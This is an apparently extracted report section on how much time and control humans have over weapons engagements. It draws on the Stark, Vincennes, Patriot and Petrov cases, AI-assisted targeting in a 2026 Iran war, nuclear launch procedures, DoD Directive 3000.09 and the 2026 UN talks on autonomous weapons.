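Most software changes can wait, but a crew facing an incoming missile has a deadline set by the missile's speed and its distance when the radar detected it. Other uses of force allow more time. Staff planning an air strike on a factory may have days, and a president warned of a nuclear attack may have minutes.

### From detection to assessment

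Armed forces call an attack on a target an engagement. In air and missile defence it has six stages, and a person can approve or refuse at several of them.

| Stage | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar picks up an object | Very little, beyond choosing which sensors to run |
| Tracking | The computer works out the object's course and speed | Usually nothing |
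| Identification | The computer or crew decide what the object is and whose it is | Confirm or change the label |
| Decision | The computer or crew decide whether to engage, and with which weapon | Approve, veto, or set a mode in advance |
| Firing | The launcher or gun fires | Hold fire up to the last moment |
| Assessment | The radar shows whether the shot hit | Approve another shot |

Identification is often the hardest stage. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), ships and batteries send a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and its transponder answers. A valid military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean an enemy or a broken transponder.

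### A missile's time budget

If a ship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and an anti-ship missile flies at a height of 3 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile then reaches the ship in 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

As in the earlier missile example, tracking and the interceptor's flight use up part of that time. What remains is

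time for a human decision = (R − d)/v − d/u − t,

where R is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, d is the shortest safe distance at which to destroy it, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed, and t is the time for tracking and classification. The table assumes that the interceptor averages 600 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, and that tracking and classification take 10 seconds.

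| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches the ship | 83 s | 28 s |
| Missile is 5 km away | 67 s | 22 s |
| Latest launch of the interceptor | 58 s | 14 s |
| Time left for a human decision | 48 s | 4 s |

An operator can press a button in four seconds but can hardly check anything first. If four of the slower missiles arrive together, one operator has to divide the 48 seconds among them, which leaves 12 seconds for each. If the crew want time for a second shot, including 5 seconds to see that the first has missed, they have only 28 seconds to approve the first. Against the faster missile, they have no time for a second shot.

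A radar aircraft overhead that detected the missile at 100 kilometres would add 250 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 83 against the faster one. A ship without such an aircraft needs a way to fire before anyone could examine the target.

Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun on US warships, fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles that come within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*. A missile crosses that last mile in about two to five seconds, depending on its speed, so the crew have to decide in advance whether to let the gun fire automatically. The risk of this pre-authorisation is that the gun may fire at something harmless that moves like a missile.

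### Four cases compared

The following cases differ in whether the machine's data was right and in what people did with it.

| Case | The machine's data | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Stark*, 1987 | Right: radar tracked the attacking aircraft | Didn't prepare the ship's defences in time | 37 sailors died |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | Right about height: the aircraft was climbing | Reported that it was descending, and fired | 290 people on an airliner died |
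| Patriot, 2003 | Wrong: it classified two allied aircraft as missiles | Relied on the classification | 3 aircrew died |
| Petrov, 1983 | Wrong: it reported five American missiles | Reported a false alarm | No retaliation |

### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate *Stark* with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf. The Navy completed its inquiry that June, and the version it released (US Navy, 2018) has the investigators' opinions blacked out but gives a detailed chronology.

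The crew had the fighter on radar by about 21:01. Two minutes later, a specialist asked to send it a warning, and the officer in charge of the ship's defence told him to wait. At about 21:05 the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed. The officer saw the turn at about 21:07, around the time the fighter launched its first missile. He tried to reach the captain and ordered radio warnings. The first missile hit at about 21:09.

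Phalanx was in stand-by throughout. Its operator had gone to the toilet about 20 minutes before the attack, and nobody had replaced him. Nobody ordered the crew to engage, and the ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, said there had been no time to switch Phalanx to automatic. He normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might fire at non-hostile low-flying aircraft, he said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. That was a reasonable concern in a busy stretch of sea, but in manual Phalanx did nothing unless somebody acted.

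The crew had time to prepare, since eight minutes passed between radar contact and the first hit, and about four between the fighter's turn and that hit. *Stark* shows what can happen when a defence holds fire unless a human approves it and the crew don't recognise the threat. It doesn't show that a careful human decision was too slow, because nobody was making one for most of that time.

The attack on *Stark* also doesn't show that automatic mode would have saved the ship. The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But a badly connected wire had been causing the Phalanx gun to fail one of its tests intermittently. Unnamed officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*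 also said that the gun should have sounded an alarm even in manual mode, and were troubled by reports that it hadn't.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on *Stark*, the US Navy made it clearer to its captains in the Gulf that they didn't have to wait for an enemy to fire first. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran used for both civilian and military flights. It was Iran Air Flight 655, on its way to Dubai. Will Rogers, the captain of *Vincennes*, had it shot down.

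The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that time, while also directing the fight against the boats. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide.

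The mistake began at the identification stage. An operator received a military IFF signal and attached it to the airliner, which was transmitting only a civilian code. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but the crew treated it as an F-14 fighter. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the flight schedule in the dark control room and wrongly reported that no flight was due. The flight was late, and the airports were in different time zones.

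Then a crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's own recordings show that the aircraft climbed the whole time. Navy doctors suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have seen the true height on his console, but he didn't look. He passed the reports on and later explained that he "had no reason to doubt them".

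That check would have taken seconds, so the crew failed to make it as much because of stress and divided attention as because of a lack of time. Better displays might have helped, because the large screens Rogers used couldn't show changes in an aircraft's altitude.

The correct height might not have stopped Rogers from firing. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one fact would have settled the matter, since the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered repeated warnings. The inquiry said only that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the data in the ship's computer.

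A second officer also approved the *Vincennes* engagement. Rogers told his superior, the commander of the regional task force, that he intended to engage an approaching F-14, and the commander agreed on condition that Rogers warn it first. But the commander had no usable live data link to the ship, so he couldn't verify the report. His approval was unlikely to catch the error because it relied on the same mistaken identification.

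This is good evidence against treating human approval as a safeguard in itself. It gives little support for letting the computer decide, because Aegis, the ship's combat system, couldn't identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed in the system as "unidentified assumed hostile", and a rule to fire automatically at approaching aircraft in that category would have killed the same people.

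### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS, an engineering psychologist who worked on it from the late 1970s describes it as one of the first US battlefield systems that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight. Patriot has semi-automatic and automatic modes.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, the system had classified the aircraft as missiles. The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine missiles in 30 days, while allied aircraft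 flew about 41,000 sorties.

When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very reliable classifier can produce a large share of mistaken shots. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But the system engaged only 11 targets, the two aircraft and nine missiles, so 18 per cent of its engagements were against friends, which matches the US Army Research Laboratory's figure. An operator who trusted every classification would have been wrong in nearly one engagement in five, despite being right about almost every aircraft in the sky.

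The crews had few other ways to check. The board found that military IFF performed very poorly and that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that cited training as another cause. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

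Both investigations led to calls for more human control. The board wanted operators to oversee major actions more closely, and Armed Forces Journal reports that the laboratory advised rethinking Patriot's automation and the expertise its crews need. More human control makes sense when missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are common. Under a heavy missile attack, though, extra approval could let missiles through, and the batteries did well against missiles in 2003. The board counted eight of their nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

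The losses show that a crew with no independent view of the target adds little protection when the software is wrong. They don't show how often operators prevented a mistake, because a count of aircraft shot down leaves out any that a crew correctly spared. The board also said there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the satellites' sensors.

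No official inquiry is public, and the story depends largely on interviews that Petrov and other former officers gave years later. Petrov said he had expected a real first strike to involve many more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the new warning system. Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles wouldn't have come within its range for several more minutes. He later said he had been about fifty-fifty on whether the alarm was real.

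Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real American attack to involve more than five missiles. The Patriot crews had no such independent reason to doubt their system. But Petrov's expectations could also have misled him, as the *Vincennes* crew's expectations misled them. If the United States had begun a real war with five missiles, Soviet leaders would have lost some of the few minutes they had to respond because of his reasoning.

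Petrov, whom people sometimes credit with preventing a nuclear war, had no power to launch missiles. His superiors could have questioned the alarm even if he had passed it on as genuine. His decision removed one chance of disaster, but nobody knows how large it was. We also can't estimate from one success what share of false alarms duty officers would catch.

### Targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Staff planning air strikes usually have more time than a ship's crew. A factory will still be there tomorrow, although a truck carrying a missile launcher may not be. If nobody approves a strike, the aircraft stays on the ground and planners can usually try again, but a wrong decision can still be impossible to undo.

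The United States relied heavily on software to plan its attacks on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. It grew into a system that speeds up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it (Al-Monitor, 2026). According to *Could military AI use be on the agenda* (Wang, 2026), the current version, Palantir's Maven Smart System, collected data from many sources and recommended possible operations. Senior officials told reporters that it identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

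Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. After the first day, the average was about 300 targets a day.

The published accounts of human involvement are much less precise. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) says that humans select all the targets. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports experts' warnings that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. Both could be true, because a person can select a target after studying it for a day or after glancing at a list. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says that the US military reportedly uses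 Maven for targeting information but that the details are unclear.

The time available for each decision depends as much on the number of reviewers as on the speed of the software. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 people. Ten people would have about seven minutes for each target in the same shift. A Rudaw opinion piece cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day after large language models were added, up from fewer than 100. If ten reviewers had to examine all 5,000, they would have less than a minute and a half for each.

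Palantir's comparison also implies very little time for each decision. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 analysts had needed six months to target 1,000 sites for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person now did the equivalent in two weeks. If that person worked ten eight-hour days, each site would get less than five minutes. However, Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his figure may not include later checks by lawyers and commanders.

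None of these numbers measures how long anyone examined a target. US planners probably chose many of the first day's targets months or years before the war, so 1,000 strikes in a day doesn't mean 1,000 reviews in a day. Reviewers may never see most of the 5,000 targets the software can process. The Pentagon hasn't published the figures needed to judge the checkpoint: how many proposals reached reviewers, how long they spent on each and how many they refused.

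On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish whether software proposed the target or how carefully anyone checked it.

Faster software could give people more time to check targets. If it cut the analysis of a target from eight hours to one, planners could use some of the seven hours saved to look for signs of civilians, or use all seven to find more targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said the tools helped commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to GZERO Media. Acting before the enemy can react is a good reason to hurry when a launcher is about to move, but a much weaker one when the target is a building.

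Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, told The National (*AI at war in Iran*, 2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to produce targets quickly. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that armed forces may trade human consideration for speed as they get used to such tools. This pressure comes from people's choices about tempo and staffing, so commanders could reduce it by slowing the strikes or adding reviewers, options that the captain of a ship under missile attack does not have.

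### Nuclear release

A nuclear-armed missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. Under launch on warning, a country fires its land-based missiles after its sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States keeps this option.

Suppose it takes 8 minutes to detect and assess an attack, 3 minutes to get the president on a call, and 9 minutes to send the order and get the missiles safely out of their silos. These steps take 20 minutes in total, so the president has 10 minutes to decide if the warheads arrive after 30 minutes, and no time if they arrive after 12.

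The two-person rule applies to the people who carry out a launch order, not to the president, who can give the order without anyone else's agreement. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers compare the codes in the order with codes from a locked safe. They must then turn their launch switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another launch centre has to do the same.

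This checkpoint takes very little time because the officers check only whether the order is genuine, not whether the warning is accurate. If one officer in 1,000 would launch without an order, and the two officers in a crew act independently, only one crew in a million would do so. Requiring two officers also makes a crew more likely to fail to carry out a genuine order. If each officer had a 5 per cent chance of failing, almost 10 per cent of crews would fail. The armed forces can accept that because other crews can launch the same missiles.

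Coded locks guard against a crew that agrees to act without orders, or a thief who steals a weapon. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. The weapon won't arm until someone enters a code that the people guarding it don't have. If an attack destroys the headquarters before it can send the code, the weapon is useless.

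A lock also protects nothing if everyone knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said the Air Force kept the missiles' launch code at eight zeros for years so that entering it wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Human review of a launch on warning is worth the delay, even though one could argue that the time may be so short that a computer should order the launch. Launching on warning saves the country's land-based missiles, about 400 in the American case, from destruction in their silos, but it doesn't stop the incoming warheads. If the president waits too long, the country may lose those missiles, but its submarines at sea can still retaliate hours or days later. Launching because of a false alarm, however, starts a nuclear war. In the earlier formula, D is large but L is far larger, so the delay is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only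 some false alarms.

Every attack warning that either superpower is known to have received was a false alarm. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false reports of incoming missiles. In both cases, staff checked directly with the satellites and radars and found no missiles. They could do this in minutes because those sensors provided evidence independent of the faulty display.

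Supporters of launch on warning answer that it helps to prevent a real attack, since an enemy gains little by aiming at silos that may be empty when its warheads land. They also worry that an attack could kill the president or cut communications before anyone could order the submarines to retaliate. These arguments support keeping the option of a quick launch, but they don't require launching without human approval. Wang notes that in 2024 China and the United States reached an understanding that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

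According to former Soviet officials, the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter that could pass the power to launch to officers in a deep bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. This let the leaders wait for better evidence of an attack, knowing that retaliation was possible even if they died. Engineers considered a fully automatic version, but by these accounts the final decision stayed with the officers.

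## What do the rules on weapons require of the human?

A ship's crew with four seconds to decide can't examine a target, so requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the ship open to the fastest missiles. American policy doesn't require this, although many people believe it does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had always been "in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities.

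The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), doesn't support the official's claim. The phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in its policy, review rules or definitions. The directive lets the armed forces build and use autonomous weapon systems, which pick and attack their own targets once activated, if the weapons meet certain conditions.

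### The standard in Directive 3000.09

The main condition is that the weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders and operators can exercise that judgment well before the weapon fires. Suppose a commander knows there are no civilian ships in a stretch of sea, and sends a drone there for one hour to attack any warship it finds. She has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, but she never sees the ship the drone hits.

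Other requirements make the standard more specific. The armed forces must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. Operators must have a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator before continuing. Requiring that input is close to having a checkpoint in the middle of an attack, but designers can avoid the wait by making the weapon break off instead.

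The directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to follow the law of war. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties apply whether or not the weapon picks its own targets.

These rules do not require that the weapon never make a mistake. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. The earlier cost test similarly counts the loss from refusing a sound action.

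### Who selects the target?

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator selects.

| Class | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets | A homing missile fired at a chosen ship |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects its own targets | A drone that searches an area for enemy radars |
| Operator-supervised autonomous (a type of autonomous weapon) | Activates the weapon and can stop its attacks | A ship's gun in automatic mode with the crew watching |

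A semi-autonomous weapon may by itself find and track possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and choose the moment to fire. One human decision can also cover several strikes, because a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group. If an officer selects a column of eight tanks, missiles that divide the eight among themselves are still semi-autonomous. They would be autonomous if she sent them to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley, because a model of tank is not a specific group and she wouldn't know which tanks they would find.

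The same weapon can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. A missile that finds its target only after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in its view. On a crowded road, the same missile might hit something that nobody chose. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that could run fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous, and only policy keeps them that way. A commander under pressure could lift that restriction much faster than an engineer could redesign the weapon.

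### Approval before the weapon exists

The 2023 directive keeps the two rounds of senior approval that the 2012 version required for many autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must now agree in each round.

At the development stage, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, limits the attack in time and area, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they need evidence from tests and training, a way to monitor changes that could cause failures, and proof that programmers can correct the software quickly. A later version needs two new approvals if its software, mission, surroundings or targets differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

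This moves the checkpoint from the single shot to the weapon's design and deployment. The officials can take months over their review without slowing any engagement, but they can't see the situation in which the weapon will fire. Suppose the weapon selects a wrong target once in 500 engagements and the armed forces use it 5,000 times. One set of approvals would then have allowed about ten wrong attacks. If an operator had time to check each target and caught half the errors, she would have stopped about five of those attacks. The officials could prevent more errors than she could by requiring more accurate software, but they couldn't stop an error as it happened.

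Early approval also changes what each person can answer for. The officials can explain why they accepted an error rate, and the commander can explain why she sent the weapon to that place at that time. Nobody can explain why the weapon selected a particular vehicle, so some of the responsibility gap remains.

### The exemptions

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
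- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks too fast or too numerous for ordinary control;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The supervised weapons are exempt from senior review only if they target "materiel", a military term for equipment that includes aircraft with people inside. Phalanx, the gun that defends US warships against missiles, appears to qualify when it runs in automatic mode under the crew's supervision. A Patriot battery defending a base probably does too. The exemption makes sense where an incoming missile leaves no time for a checkpoint, but it removes senior review for a use in which Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons must still go through testing,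 operator training and legal review.

The directive doesn't apply to mines or cyber weapons. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for any other weapon. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the rules also bind only the Department of Defense, not the CIA, the police or border agencies.

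Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how well the senior review works. FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that in 2022, ten years after the first directive, no part of the department had triggered the full process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through it since. Perhaps few weapons needed a review, or perhaps developers chose exempt designs to avoid one. In that case, the review could still make weapons safer if the exempt designs leave more to the operator.

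### Is "appropriate" too vague?

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Critics often complain that "appropriate" has no clear meaning. If one official thinks a drone may search for targets for ten minutes and another would allow ten hours, the directive gives no basis for deciding which is wrong.

The American government replies that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. A crew defending a ship has far less time to decide than a planner choosing a building to bomb, so a rule strict enough for the planner might get the crew killed. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology.

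That is a good argument against one fixed rule for all weapons, but it doesn't show that the directive needs to leave the levels undefined. The Pentagon could set different minimums for different uses. For example, it might let a ship's gun fire automatically at incoming missiles but require a person to approve each target in a city.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to be more specific in its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the draft would require of these systems:

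- human operators can supervise them, intervene and stop them;
- a fail-safe lets people take manual control;
- controllers receive enough data to monitor them;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The draft would also write the senior review into law and set up a database of failures and near misses. Records of near misses would be particularly useful because they could show how often people stop an error. But the draft keeps the word "appropriate", and it requires supervision, not approval of each shot. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

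The human-judgment rules are in a committee's draft, which isn't binding until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. They don't appear to have become law by early December. In October, The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that section 917 of the same draft, which would create a command for robotic systems, was still only in the Senate's version.

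### Does the 2023 directive still stand?

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum called NSPM-11, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a legal summary, warned that the update could radically change the American approach. No replacement seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

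Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the hurry. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to the deaths of allied troops and civilians. He added that an enemy might deliberately cause such an incident, by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly, to get the host country to close its bases to American forces. If he is right, a faster review could lead to the loss of bases and so slow the armed forces.

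The Pentagon's leaders weigh the risks differently. A January memo called for an "AI-first" force. In a speech the same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). By the earlier test, he was claiming that delay does more harm than the errors review would prevent. That may be true of some weapons but not others, and he gave no figures for either harm.

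In April the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg saw the unpublished text, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", or from in the loop to on the loop in this report's terms. The Pentagon replied that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The two statements could both be true, because the chapter is about future systems and the reply was about present ones.

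### Can the early checkpoint keep up?

If approval happens mainly before a weapon enters service, the value of that approval depends on the people who test and monitor the weapon. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" principles. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

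The office that oversees the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

The GAO wasn't examining the senior review of autonomous weapons, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage or weren't weapons. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the same plan, and the senior officials must confirm before fielding that monitoring is in place, which will be hard if the project's own staff don't know whether it is.

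The workload is likely to grow. On 30 September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November said the command should begin operating on 1 October 2027 and set a deadline of 7 January for proposing its commander to the president, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The project's leaders promised in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

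Project Agincourt is about buying and organising drones. It doesn't change who may approve an attack, but it could strain the senior review. If the armed forces had 50 autonomous weapons that needed the review, and changed each one substantially four times a year, each change would need approval before development and again before fielding. Officials would have to give 400 approvals a year, or more than one every working day. Like the bank's overloaded reviewer, they would have to either let changes wait or review them quickly. Combat performance is useful evidence, but it is only available after the weapon has been fired at people.

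### Meaningful human control and the ICRC

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. People who use it generally mean that someone must understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will do, and be able to limit or stop it. A commander who sends a drone to search a city for six hours might satisfy the American standard if the officials thought that level of judgment appropriate, but she would have trouble showing that she could foresee the drone's targets.

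American officials have objected that control isn't the same as judgment, because an operator can have complete control of a weapon and still approve each strike by reflex. That is a fair point, but it applies just as well to a senior official who signs a review without reading it. "Meaningful" control is also no more precise than "appropriate" judgment until someone sets conditions for it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls for a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target humans, and restrict the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The restrictions it has suggested since 2021 include human supervision and limits on the types of target and on where, how widely and how long a weapon may operate. The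 campaign Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous systems.

Neither proposal would require a person to approve every shot. Under the ICRC's rules, a ship's crew could still let its gun fire automatically at missiles, because the targets are objects, the area is small and the crew can switch the gun off. The main disagreement with the United States is over outright bans. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons that target people and would only require the senior officials to review them.

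### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The reported Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 can test these definitions. The American directive doesn't bind Russia, but its categories can describe a Russian weapon. To classify the drone, an investigator would have to find out what its crew had selected before it attacked.

| What the crew did | Class under the US directive | Under the ICRC's proposal |
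|---|---|---|
| Guided the drone to the target by hand | Outside the directive if it counts as a manually guided munition | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Chose one target, which the drone then followed by itself | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Sent it to attack any vehicle of a certain type in an area | Autonomous | Banned if unpredictable, otherwise restricted |
| Sent it to attack any person it detected | Autonomous | Banned |

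A report that the drone used AI wouldn't show whether its crew chose the target, because image recognition can either choose a target or help the drone stay on one the crew chose. A video link wouldn't prove that the crew chose the target either, since a weapon that attacks unless somebody stops it is still autonomous. The wreckage might show what the drone was able to do, but an investigator would need its logs or the crew's orders to learn which mode it was in.

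A News notes that public information doesn't always show how involved people were in a particular attack. A ban that depends on the operator's role is therefore hard to enforce from outside. A ban on autonomous attacks in towns would have the same problem. A ban on owning a certain kind of drone would be easier to check, but it would also cover drones that people steer by hand.

### The UN talks

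Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. The delegates agreed that a group of government experts should develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. They did not agree that it would be legally binding, and the experts will also make a recommendation on that question.

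About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

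Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the conference's result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Her optimism has some basis, because the experts had agreed on elements of a possible text before the conference. But they reached that agreement by leaving the text's legal status open, and the conference left it open too. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October.

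The countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one without the others, as many countries did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty might make the weapons less respectable, but it wouldn't bind the states that stayed out, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban.

### Two understandings between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement had no means of verification, but it covered only one decision, and each country already had strong reasons not to leave that decision to a computer.

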